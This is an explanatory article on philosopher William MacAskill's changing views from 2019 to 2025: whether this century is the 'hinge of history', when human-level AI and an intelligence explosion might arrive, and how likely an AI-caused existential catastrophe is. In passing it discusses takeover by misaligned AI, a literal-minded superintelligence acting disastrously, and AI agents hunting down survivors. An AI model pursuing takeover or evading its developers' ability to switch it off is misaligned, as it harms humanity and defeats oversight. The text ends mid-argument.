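# William MacAskill's AI timelines and risk estimates, 2019 to 2025

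## MacAskill's 2019 argument that this century is probably not special

William MacAskill is a philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how people can do the most good with their money and time. He helped found three of its organisations (Giving What We Can, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours). After years as a philosopher at Oxford, he now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very capable AI. In 2019 he thought this century was unlikely to be the decisive one in human history. By 2025 he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, and put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%.

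Human-level AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), is AI that can do about all the cognitive work a human can. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or another named level of AI, will arrive. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability, driven largely by AI improving AI. A takeoff is an AI-driven jump in the pace of economic or technological growth, called "fast" or "slow" depending on how sudden it is. A growth mode is a long period with one typical rate of economic growth, such as the farming or industrial era. MacAskill's 2025 benchmark for rapid change is a "century in a decade", meaning at least as much technological progress in ten years as would usually take a hundred.

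Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In an AI takeover, AI systems with their own aims permanently take control from humans, whether or not humans die out. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and "strong" longtermism holds that it is the main one. Outside-view forecasts start from base rates and long-run trends, while inside-view forecasts start from a detailed model of how the thing being forecast works. In 2019 MacAskill relied heavily on the outside view.

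### The claim and what hung on it

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that humanity was living through its "most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill took up the idea in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on September 3, 2019. He had noticed that longtermists also tended to believe they were living at the hinge of history, and guessed that many of those he knew would give this a probability above 30%. Longtermism doesn't require this belief, since someone can hold that the far future matters most and still expect a later century to offer better chances of influencing it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) restated the claim as saying that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

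MacAskill used "influential" in a narrower sense than "important". He called one time more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than at the second, provided the altruist must spend it on direct work instead of investing it. A time's influence therefore depends on what people know as well as on their opportunities. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole course of humanity, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one. Influence also depends on population. The 17th century had about a fifth as many people as the 20th, so a single altruist might have achieved more in it even if fewer important things happened.

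The definition serves a practical question, whether altruists should spend their resources now or save them for later. MacAskill calculated that money invested at a 5% real return grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of that economy grows sevenfold. "Investment" here includes recruiting more altruists. Only an unusually good set of opportunities today would justify giving up so much, and a believer in the hinge thinks we have one. (Saving also assumes that the money keeps its purpose. Commenters on the post doubted that institutions hold to their founders' values for a century; MacAskill thought a careful small donor could keep the yearly risk of loss below a 2% return.)

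He was arguing against two views of the present. One, the Value Lock-In view, holds that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it fix their values for as long as civilisation lasts. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, an AI improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. From then on, the goals of the AI or its controllers determine what happens to every resource in reach. If that story is right, and people now can affect the outcome, the present is far more influential than any other period.

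The Time of Perils view, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's, holds that nuclear weapons, and before long engineered pathogens, give humanity the power to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to hold back. Within a few centuries, on this view, people will become wise enough or spread to other planets, and the risk of extinction will fall. The view depends on that fall because if the risk stays high for good, the future is probably short and there is much less to protect, and if it rises, later generations face the more urgent task. People today must also be able to reduce the risk. Because the view requires more than a high risk today, MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that his case against the hinge was not an argument that existential risk is low.

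### From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000

MacAskill argued that if civilisation lasts n centuries, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1/n before considering any evidence. He based this on the self-sampling assumption, which says you should reason as if you were randomly chosen from all the people who ever live. By the same reasoning, a resident of Scotland starts with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of its 100 funniest people.

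The 2019 post roughly estimates n. MacAskill gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, about when the last stars form, and that chance alone gives an expected million centuries. He then counted only the first tenth of them, since later centuries have less future left to affect, and arrived at a prior of 1 in 100,000. In March 2020 he added that he had misstated the prior and had meant 1/n for a given n. The paper's figures are even lower. It puts the chance of being among the million most influential people at 1 in 100 million if a hundred trillion people are to come, and at 1 in a million trillion if a trillion trillion are.

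Evidence can raise a low prior. The Bayes factor measures by how much, and is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. MacAskill reasoned that if we did live at the hinge, we would almost certainly see apparent signs of it, so he put the first probability at about 1. If we did not, such signs would still appear in perhaps one century out of a hundred. He thought this estimate was conservative, given how momentous the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed at the time. Dividing 1 by 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 100.

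| Starting probability | Bayes factor | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 (a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05) | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 ("decisive" evidence by convention) | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | about 1 in 11 |

Reaching exactly 1 in 10 takes a factor of about 11,000, which MacAskill rounded to 10,000. He thought the arguments for lock-in and for a time of perils were far weaker than that. They were informal and concerned events that had not happened, and few outside critics had examined them closely. He saw little reason to give them much more weight than a single well-run trial.

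The 0.01 is the least certain number in this calculation because it puts every kind of apparent sign into one class, counting a preacher's conviction in 1520 the same as a working machine. MacAskill accepted that some evidence would overwhelm the prior. He told Wiblin and Harris that it would be extremely strong evidence if you were the US president and your staff had just built AGI and were waiting for instructions. Nobody had anything like that evidence in January 2020, but his conclusion was always open to revision as AI progressed.

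MacAskill also thought it "fishy" to conclude that we live at the most important moment ever, because the conclusion is improbable and bad reasoning would explain how we reached it. Any particular order of a shuffled deck has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, and we don't doubt the order we see when we deal the cards. But if they come out in perfect order, suit by suit, we conclude that nobody shuffled them, because that would make the result likely. Our reasoning about the present could go wrong because present events are more vivid than future ones, and because people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to find the risk high. MacAskill cited Li Si, a Qin dynasty thinker who urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". He also suggested that we might be living in a simulation, since our descendants would probably simulate the most important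 periods most often, but he thought ordinary error was the likelier explanation.

Some facts do support the view that this century is unusually influential. Humanity is young, lives on one planet and is small in number compared with what it could become. Its economy is also growing at a rate that cannot last: at 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10^19 times today's world product for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill considered the argument from rapid growth the strongest one against his own view, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pressed a version of it in the comments. But the same facts will probably hold for the next few centuries, so they are weak evidence that this one is special. Fast change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

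These considerations took MacAskill from his prior to a credence of between 0.1% and 1%, an interval he described in the post as "very made-up and very unstable". In January 2020 he repeated it to Wiblin and Harris as the result of outside-view arguments alone, leaving out the Bostrom–Yudkowsky arguments to show how much they had to overcome. He did not think that adding them raised the credence to a "significant" level, which the 2019 post defines as more than 10%. These figures are for this century being the hinge, not for AGI or catastrophe. A century could contain both and still not be the hinge, if nobody alive could do much about them or if a later century offered more opportunity for influence. The paper allows that our time may be highly influential, and MacAskill's book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), describes the present as a time of unusual influence over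 the long run.

### Disputes over the prior

MacAskill had expected his critics to defend the evidence for lock-in or extinction, but the philosopher Toby Ord, a fellow founder of effective altruism, challenged the prior. Ord wrote in the comments on the 2019 post that extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and an early occurrence rules out later ones, so early centuries should get more of the probability. He first used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not occurred in n periods a 1/(n+2) chance of occurring in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for the coming century is roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord then measured time in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, and by that measure the chance is about 5%, or 2.5% on a variant he preferred. Modest evidence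 would raise the chance above 10%.

MacAskill replied that Ord had instead estimated the chance that a decisive event occurs, and that the rule gives wrong answers for superlatives. Under the rule, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever to live, even knowing that billions would follow. If only three people ever live, the rule gives them chances of being the most influential that add up to 3/4, although one of them must be. The result also depends on whether the count starts with humans, with mammals or with the industrial revolution. Ord's prior also makes it very likely that the decisive event has already happened; Ord admitted that the cleanest version left only a 1 in 2,001 chance that it had not.

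Ord had a good answer to part of this, which was that MacAskill's own prior is also suspicious because it makes extinction or lock-in in the next century almost impossible before anyone examines the risks. Both priors are uncomfortable, but they differ less than they first appear to, because MacAskill agreed that earlier people are more likely to be influential and counted this as evidence instead of building it into his prior. Ord's 5% should therefore be compared with MacAskill's 0.1% to 1%, not with 1 in 100,000, so the two differ by a factor of 5 to 50.

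MacAskill had more trouble with extinction. William Kiely, another commenter, pointed out that if civilisation ends this century, this is automatically the most influential century left, so the probability that it is the most influential must be at least as high as the probability that civilisation ends in it. MacAskill admitted that he had averaged over possible futures incorrectly, and told Wiblin and Harris that he did not feel "super comfortable" with how his priors handled extinction. In his defence, he argued that longtermists should focus on worlds where a vast future is possible, because their actions matter most there.

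In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply in the journal *Analysis*, Mogensen (2022) turned this into a formal objection. If N is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N. This can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N, because short futures contribute most to the expected value of 1/N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the prior is at least 1 in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. Mogensen also thought that MacAskill was addressing a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge is a time when survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim includes humanity's survival into an enormous future, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about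 extinction.

This objection succeeds against using the tiny prior to judge Parfit's claim. It has less force when the prior is applied to the narrower claim MacAskill wanted to test, that we are exceptionally influential *and* a vast future follows. But the choice between saving and spending must also account for short futures, since money saved for people who never exist does no good. MacAskill recognised this by treating the yearly risk of extinction as a separate discount on saving, in a model of philanthropy by the economist Philip Trammell. A low credence that we live at the hinge of history therefore does not by itself determine whether to save or spend.

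Greg Lewis worried about how such a prior would affect behaviour. If the prior is always tiny and the evidence at the time is always weak, nobody will ever be confident of living at the hinge, including the people who do, and they will save until it is too late. Lewis suggested acting on the strongest signs of a hinge even when they are probably false. An estimate of 1% might justify dropping everything else if no estimate that high were likely for another thousand years. MacAskill agreed that action does not require high credence. He thought it depends on how today's estimate compares with the estimates people can expect later, and he could imagine future evidence that would convince him. But he found it hard to believe in a 1% chance for this decade and a far smaller one for each of the next 99 decades. He favoured a mixed strategy, with some people working on present risks and others preparing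 for later.

Lewis's second point may be more damaging. Donors can only pass resources to times within their reach, perhaps the next thousand years, so the billions of years beyond that are irrelevant to their choice. Over ten centuries, the 1/n rule gives this one a prior of 1 in 10. MacAskill accepted that the claim was much more plausible when restricted to this period, but answered that a later century within the thousand years was still a better choice.

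### The argument from rising influence

MacAskill's other main argument, which does not depend on the prior, is that people in the future should be able to do more good with the same resources than we can. Influence has risen because knowledge has risen, and knowledge will probably go on rising. MacAskill notes that an educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that the sun went round the Earth, and regarded slavery as natural. If that person had money to give away, almost any longtermist today would prefer that they had passed it on to later generations. The case is weaker for 1920 or 1970, but MacAskill thought it still held, because the idea of nuclear winter dates from the 1980s, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* in 1984.

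This depends partly on one's view of ethics. Scientific knowledge clearly improves, but a Victorian who cared only about Victorian values had no reason to entrust the money to us. MacAskill, who leans towards moral realism (the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks), expected later generations to understand better what is worth wanting.

MacAskill's historical premise was also weaker than he first thought. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as an influence on the post, pointed out in the comments that Alan Turing, John von Neumann and other pioneers had discussed machines surpassing humans when the field of AI began, and that far-sighted people had feared engineered plagues since the early 20th century. A longtermist in 1960 could have found these problems when almost no one else was working on them. MacAskill conceded that his claim about earlier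 decades was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong". He still thought a longtermist donor in 1960 would have done more good by saving the money for later. He suspected that by the 1980s the same donor might well have moved on to nanotechnology, a danger that later looked much less pressing.

Mogensen found the argument at odds with MacAskill's own method. It relies on our being more influential than everyone before us, which is the kind of flattering claim we should distrust under the self-sampling assumption. The line between spending and investing is also unclear. Recruiting altruists counts as investment, while reshaping a society's values through its religion apparently counts as direct spending. The obvious fix would be to call anything done for the distant future an investment, but then all longtermist work would be investment, and longtermists would have no choice to make between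 spending and investing.

Mogensen's last objection is that a donor in any year has to choose between spending and investing in that year. If the good done by each has risen at the same rate since 1600, MacAskill's upward trend is real but gives the donor no reason to save.

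## When human-level AI would arrive and how fast change would follow

When AGI arrives and how fast change follows are separate questions. AGI could arrive in 2030, for example, and still take fifty years to spread through the economy. In 2019 and 2020, MacAskill gave numerical estimates of the speed of change but not of the date of AGI. In 2025 he discussed both.

### Gradual progress and narrow tools

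MacAskill (2019) said in *Ask Me Anything!*, an August question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had recently changed some of his views, including on AI takeoff. He put the chance of a medium or fast takeoff in the next hundred years at less than 10%, and gave as an example world GDP doubling within six months because of progress in AI. He also considered slower takeoffs much less likely than he used to, but gave no number. He asked readers to treat all this as casual conversation, since he might soon change his mind again.

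He had reached these views by extending trends. Machines have been taking over physical and mental work for centuries, and he expected AI to continue this at about the same pace. On a single task, AI tends to go from far below human level to far above it in a few years. Progress from one kind of task to another, such as from chess to Go, is slower because some tasks are orders of magnitude harder to automate than others.

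MacAskill expected AI to stay narrow for a similar reason. Inventors mostly build specialised tools, and a general tool is usually worse at each job, as a Swiss army knife is a poor knife and a poor saw. Work on slightly more general tasks, such as driving, had gone slowly because unusual situations were so hard to handle. He also gave less weight than before to the Bostrom–Yudkowsky arguments for a sudden jump. They predated deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind modern AI, and he found them hard to reconcile with the progress researchers were making.

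A commenter called nonn accepted that the chance of AGI, or of an industrial revolution, in a randomly chosen century is below 5%, but argued that a few observations should raise it quickly. In nonn's view, someone who saw working engines, surplus food and stable politics should have put the chance of an industrial revolution above 20%. Nonn thought there were comparable signs for AI by 2019, including computers approaching the scale of the brain. Another commenter, Tobias Baumann, defended MacAskill by arguing that events as transformative as the industrial revolution are rare. Both started from a low base rate and disagreed mainly about how much weight to give the evidence from AI itself.

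When Baumann asked about transformative AI, MacAskill declined to give a number because he didn't want to anchor himself. He said it very likely wouldn't arrive this century, but he counted AI as transformative only if it started a new growth mode. AGI that merely kept automation on its existing trend would have been consistent with his forecast. He also doubted that a technology would start the next growth mode, since the leading explanations of the industrial revolution point to coal and colonies, liberal laws, high wages or culture. He thought a new system of government might start it instead.

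### Christiano's argument from past growth

In his comments on the hinge post, Paul Christiano argued for another speed-up in economic growth. MacAskill discussed the argument with Rob Wiblin in the podcast episode that Wiblin and Harris published in January 2020. Growth has sped up sharply twice, after the invention of farming and again with the industrial revolution. The economist Robin Hanson describes this history as a series of growth modes. Christiano prefers a single hyperbolic curve, on which growth keeps accelerating as the economy gets larger, but his argument does not depend on this. He measured time in doublings of output instead of years. If the next shift comes after about as many doublings as the last one did, it will probably come within 80 to 100 years.

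MacAskill thought another shift was "totally on the table" and that the wider world neglected the idea. He saw AI and the genetic enhancement of humans as the obvious candidates. But there have been only two shifts so far, and the data on them are poor. He said that Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had looked into the ancient population figures, had found them close to made up. Wiblin replied that even rough figures might show an increase, since the periods differ so much in length. MacAskill also rejected the hyperbola, because the better data look exponential within each period and the curve would have predicted infinite growth by 1960.

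MacAskill put the chance of a new growth mode within a century at about 10%, lower than Christiano did, and thought short AI timelines quite unlikely. A new growth mode does not have to double the economy in six months, so this 10% includes slower takeoffs that the 2019 figure leaves out. Two years later, in *What We Owe the Future*, he discussed AGI as a technology that could lock in values, but he also devoted a chapter to the possibility that technological progress would stagnate.

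### Three to five years

In a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill told Rob Wiblin that he took "really quite seriously" the idea of human-level AI in the next three or five years, a much earlier date than before. He also took the idea of an intelligence explosion soon afterwards much more seriously. The phrase "really quite seriously" would fit a credence of 15% as well as one of 60%.

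80,000 Hours advertised the episode with the firmer claim that a century of change packed into a decade would come "probably in three to seven years". Neither MacAskill nor Wiblin says this in the interview.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set out the case at length that same month. Their dates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* come with different degrees of confidence:

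- They see a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within ten years.
- They think it likely that AI will match human research effort within twenty years. By this they mean that AI systems together could do almost all the cognitive work in research, which is narrower than AGI.
- They consider an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century, and think it "may well begin within a decade".

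MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a range of three to six years for a more modest milestone, when AI could automate many tasks that take an expert up to a month. This assumes that the length of the machine-learning tasks leading models can generally complete keeps doubling about every seven months, as it had been. They call this a naive extrapolation. Benchmark tasks are well defined and give quick feedback, whereas real researchers must choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result.

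MacAskill expected unusually fast progress in the next five to ten years because AI was going from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and investment can make that jump only once. He and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power supplies and other limits stop that growth, probably within a decade. By the same reasoning, if AGI has not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall. They expect better algorithms to soften this effect by continuing to improve AI after the growth in computing power slows.

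### Why research would speed up

The argument for rapid change after that point is that AI grows much faster than worldwide research effort, which grows by 4% or 5% a year. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that better methods of pre-training (a model's initial training on huge amounts of data) and post-training (the refinement that follows) each made AI about three times as efficient every year, or nearly ten times together. Once AI can do a research scientist's cognitive work, total research effort will soon grow at the pace of AI instead of the pace of human recruitment, even if AI does not improve itself.

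Suppose that AI does 1% as much research as humans do and that its contribution grows tenfold a year. After one year it does about 10% as much as humans, after two years roughly the same amount, and after three years about nine times as much. From then on, the number of human researchers hardly affects the total amount of research.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a higher rate. Each year, companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and running a model of a given ability costs about a tenth as much, so the number of AI researchers they could run would grow 25-fold a year. That is about 600 times the growth rate of human research effort, even if the AI researchers never become smarter.

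Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and people working at the same time get in one another's way. Wiblin pointed out that the world has perhaps 10 or 100 times as many researchers as it had 200 years ago, but nothing like 10 or 100 times the progress. MacAskill answered that anyone who imagines the technology of 2125 has already allowed for these diminishing returns. This is only partly right, because doing the same work in a decade requires more people to work at once.

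The paper's model does allow for this. At 4% a year, human research effort would grow about fiftyfold in a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that to make the same progress in a decade, effort would have to grow at least 600-fold, which means roughly doubling every year. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative case, training runs stop growing and AI does not accelerate its own improvement, yet AI research effort still grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches ours. (Elsewhere they give the low figure as ten-billion-fold. Either is far more than the 10,000 they need.)

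MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, if the world does not agree to slow AI down. They also say that research effort would grow far faster than it does now even if AI progress became a hundred times slower. But if a 25-fold annual increase is taken as 2,400% growth, a hundredth of it is 24% a year, well short of the yearly doubling their model requires.

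MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a century of progress in a decade was "really quite likely" and also "a lowball", because the decade might bring many centuries of progress, perhaps even a thousand years' worth. He used the lower figure because he hoped it would be enough to persuade people to prepare.

### Three feedback loops

Change would be faster still if AI also improved AI. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and his Forethought colleagues Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described three ways this could happen.

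In the software loop, AI designs better algorithms, which produce better AI, which designs still better algorithms. This loop could start soonest, because developers can run a new algorithm on the chips they already have. Whether it keeps going depends on how much extra research effort improves the software. If doubling the effort at least doubles the software's performance, progress continues or accelerates. If it makes the software only 1.5 times as good, progress speeds up briefly and then fades.

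Davidson, who in MacAskill's view has modelled this in the most depth, thinks the chance that software progress feeds on itself is only 50/50. AI researchers might run short of computing power. Even if the loop sustains itself for a time, Davidson expects algorithms to become perhaps a thousand times more efficient, while the theoretical limit may be a billion times. MacAskill compared a thousandfold gain to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released about three years apart. Even without the loop, automating AI research might bring a few years' progress in one year.

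In the chip-technology loop, AI improves the design and quality of chips, so each dollar buys more computing power. This takes longer because someone still has to manufacture the new chips.

The chip-production loop removes human labour from manufacturing as well. AI controls robots, which build chips, factories and more robots. MacAskill thinks this loop is more likely to work than the software one. Two factories produce twice as much as one, and if they also produce AI that makes the next factories slightly more efficient, each doubling comes faster than the last. The loop could also grow a great deal before running out of resources. MacAskill estimates that civilisation could capture a thousand times as much energy on Earth as it does now, and a billion times more than that in space.

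MacAskill borrowed an argument from Carl Shulman about how fast change could happen. Fruit flies move, feed themselves and have brains, and in ideal conditions their total mass doubles within a week, so sufficiently advanced machines might grow as fast. MacAskill was sceptical when he first heard this. By 2025 he found it plausible, though he did not call it likely.

All this requires robots that can replace almost all skilled human labour. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to that of "an extremely drunk person". They expect AI to solve robot control and mass production to make the robots cheaper, as it did for solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

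### What could slow it down

MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours two main reasons why the speed-up might come late. The more technical one is that AI able to do everything a human scientist does could still be far off. AI might master mathematics while people still limited the pace of work in other fields, and he was unsure that knowing all of mathematics would change the world as much as the atomic bomb did.

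Wiblin asked whether physical laboratory work, rather than thinking, held science back. MacAskill replied that by one estimate labour accounts for about 80% of research and capital for 20%. But that estimate describes current research. If thinking became almost free, capital could limit how fast research moves.

He and Moorhouse give better answers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that overall technological progress depends on the average across fields, so fast progress in computer science or computational biology could make up for slow progress in particle physics. Researchers with almost unlimited thinking time could also design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. The two accept that drug trials would remain slow, and MacAskill told Wiblin that an ideal study of how early eating habits affect lifespan would take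 70 years. The argument from averages is weaker if the fast fields matter less to the world than the slow ones, a doubt MacAskill had raised about mathematics.

His other reason was social resistance, which he considered the most plausible way for change to come later than he expected. He thought most people do not want the world to accelerate this much, and governments could slow AI through "1,000 small cuts", such as environmental restrictions, without agreeing on a moratorium. Governments often act alike without a world government to make them. For example, China jailed He Jiankui, who created gene-edited twins, after an international outcry, and countries have held back from cloning humans. Wiblin added that many people in the US and UK already tell pollsters they want AI to slow down. MacAskill expected resistance to delay the change more than prevent it, because pressure to go ahead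 would build as the technology improved, until many countries could build a self-replicating factory that doubled every month.

### Comparing the forecasts

MacAskill's "less than 10%" in 2019 and "really quite likely" in 2025 refer to events of very different size, so they don't show that he raised a single probability at least fivefold. For illustration, suppose that technological progress keeps pace with world output, which normally grows by 3% a year. A century of such growth multiplies output by about 19. To fit that into ten years, output would have to grow by about 34% a year and double every 2.3 years, whereas in the 2019 example it doubles in six months.

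| Progress made in ten years at this pace | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years' worth (the normal rate) | 3% | 23 years |
| 100 years' worth (a century in a decade) | 34% | 2.3 years |
| about 470 years' worth (the 2019 example, if it continued) | 300% | 6 months |
| 1,000 years' worth | about 1,800% | under 3 months |

A century of technological progress in a decade could therefore happen without anything like the 2019 example, and someone could consistently think such progress likely and the 2019 example very unlikely. The comparison is only an illustration because output may not grow as fast as technology advances. MacAskill deliberately left GDP out of his 2025 argument. If machines made most goods very cheaply, people might spend nearly all their money on live musicians, and GDP would then be a poor measure of how much industry could produce.

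MacAskill's January 2020 estimate of 10% is a closer match, since growth of 34% a year would clearly be a new growth mode. In 2025 he thought an intelligence explosion was more likely than not this century. The match is still loose because the 2025 forecast is about AI capability rather than output, but both estimates concern a break with past trends within roughly a century. On that comparison, his probability rose from about 10% to more than 50% in five years. He had also come to take the 2019 example itself seriously, telling 80,000 Hours that a century's worth of progress might come in a single year. On the same assumptions, that means output would double in less than three months.

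## How likely he thought an AI catastrophe was

MacAskill cut his estimate of existential risk by a factor of more than 20 in 2019, then gave higher figures in 2022 and 2025. Some of his figures cover catastrophe from any cause and others cover AI alone.

| Date | Estimate | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2019 | about 20% | Existential catastrophe, any cause | This century | MacAskill |
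| August 2019 | under 1% | Existential catastrophe, any cause | This century | MacAskill |
| January 2020 | 1% | Existential catastrophe, any cause | This century | Wiblin and Harris |
| 2022 | about 3% | Takeover by misaligned AI | This century | *What We Owe the Future*, endnote 2.22 |
| March 2025 | 1% to 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | None given | 80,000 Hours |

(Misaligned AI is AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended; alignment is the work of preventing this.)

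The first three figures can be compared directly. The 2022 figure covers a single cause but is at least three times his 2019 figure for all causes together. The two don't measure quite the same thing, because an AI takeover need not be an existential catastrophe. In the book he called it an open question how good or bad a civilisation run by AI would be.

It is unclear whether MacAskill's 2025 estimate of 1% to 10% includes the risk of people using AI to seize power. He gave it when Wiblin asked about misaligned AI, and soon afterwards spoke of AI takeover as "only 10% rather than 70%", which suggests he meant takeover. But "existential risk from AI" could cover more. Later in the interview he said that seizure of power by a small group was roughly comparable in importance to AI takeover. If the estimate excludes that risk and the two are about equally likely, the total risk from AI is roughly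 twice as high. His 2022 estimate of 3% falls within the 2025 range, so the two show no clear change, although he had come to expect AGI much sooner.

MacAskill also used "existential risk" more narrowly in 2020 than its usual definition. Most of his arguments at the time were about whether something would kill everyone. He told Wiblin and Harris that he expected the future to achieve almost none of the value of the best possible one. If every such shortfall counted as an existential catastrophe, his estimate would have been far above 1%.

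### Why he put the risk at 1% or less

MacAskill had adopted the 20% from Toby Ord, whose judgement he respected. Ord's published total for the century is about 16%. When MacAskill began work on *What We Owe the Future*, he decided to form his own view. He therefore thought it more useful to ask why his number should be 1%, and not something else, than why it had fallen.

MacAskill started from base rates. He put existential risk over the past century at no more than 0.1% and assumed that the future would resemble the past. He also thought that killing everyone would be very hard. The bubonic plague killed perhaps half the people in the places it struck but had little visible effect on long-run history, and many mammal species survived the Chicxulub asteroid. Wiblin agreed about asteroids, disease and climate change, but thought AI was different because it could be an agent that hunted for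 survivors and foiled their plans. He put the chance of AI either killing everyone or taking decisions away from humans at more than 1%. The base rate is weak evidence about that risk because it comes from a century without such machines.

MacAskill next argued that a high risk of extinction would mean governments were neglecting their own interests on an enormous scale. Even if Americans cared only about themselves, he said, the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to reduce that risk by one percentage point. One percent of 300 million people is three million expected deaths, and at $10 million a life, roughly the value US regulators use, preventing them is worth $30 trillion. He also noted that people accept risks of death of perhaps 0.1% to 1% from things like driving, but rarely more. If societies tolerated much higher risks from new technology, he would expect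 frequent technological disasters, and he saw almost none.

He still used this argument in 2025, writing in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that a high existential risk would require "some truly major failure of rationality". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that such failures are normal whenever a problem calls for foresight. He gave the example of ageing, which kills nearly everyone who escapes other causes of death, yet people spend more on their local sports teams than on research to stop it. This shows that a large willingness to pay in theory need not lead to any spending. MacAskill partly allowed for this by calling the desire to survive "latent" and suggesting that warning shots could release it, but that helps only if a warning comes before the catastrophe.

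MacAskill applied the same reasoning to an arms company. He imagined BAE Systems planning a new kind of bomb after critics had argued publicly that a badly designed one would kill the designers, the board and all their families. He put the chance of the firm blowing itself up at certainly less than 1% and probably less than 0.1%, even if it was racing Lockheed Martin to market. He expected AI developers to be careful for the same reason.

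The analogy assumes that the engineers believe the warning and can tell a stable design from an unstable one. Bomb makers can test small charges, but a main point in dispute is whether tests on weaker AI would reveal the dangers of stronger AI. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If twenty projects each carried an independent 0.5% risk of killing everyone, the combined risk would be nearly 10%. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that "safe" here means only that nobody builds something that kills everyone, and that a technology could be safe in this sense and still push civilisation towards worse values. MacAskill agreed, and thought work on AI was plausibly a good way to influence those values.

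He thought people generally avoid destroying themselves, and that war was the main exception. He attributed about 90% of existential risk to wartime, because countries that act disastrously against their own interests are usually at war. If the total risk is 1%, that leaves 0.1% for peacetime. But he doubted that nuclear war would cause extinction. He thought a full nuclear winter was less likely than not even after an all-out exchange, and had found no expert who said it would kill everyone. Most of the wartime risk presumably came from other weapons, or from rivals rushing to build them. By 2025 he thought AI could make nuclear war far more dangerous. He told 80,000 Hours that if automated industry made the economy a thousand times larger, stockpiles could grow until a nuclear war carried a very large risk of extinction.

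As a check, MacAskill cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which gave a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe killing at least 95% of people by 2100, so extinction had to be even less likely. A commenter, Linch, questioned how much the site's users knew about such risks, reporting that a single comment with little information in it had moved their median forecast on a question about climate catastrophe from 24% to 10%.

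MacAskill wrote that society was doing far too little about the risk whether it was 1% or 20%, so he did not think a lower figure made AI safety less important to the world. He compared this to choosing between a $50 and a $200 carbon tax, which hardly matters while the actual tax is much too low. The lower figure mattered more for longtermists, because it made alternatives such as saving money or preventing war more competitive.

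### The arguments from before deep learning

General arguments about caution could not lower MacAskill's estimate of the risk below 1% if there was a strong specific argument that AI would be catastrophic. He had once relied heavily on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument for catastrophe, but in 2020 he explained why he no longer did.

In the version he described to Wiblin, people build an extremely powerful agent and give it a command, which it carries out literally and disastrously. Developers using deep learning instead start with a weak system and make it more capable in stages, so they can watch its behaviour, switch it off and start again. MacAskill compared this to raising a child. Such systems also learn vague concepts such as "cat" from examples rather than exact definitions. They sometimes make odd mistakes, such as taking an avocado for a cat, but he thought it would be strange for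 developers to reach AGI without fixing these.

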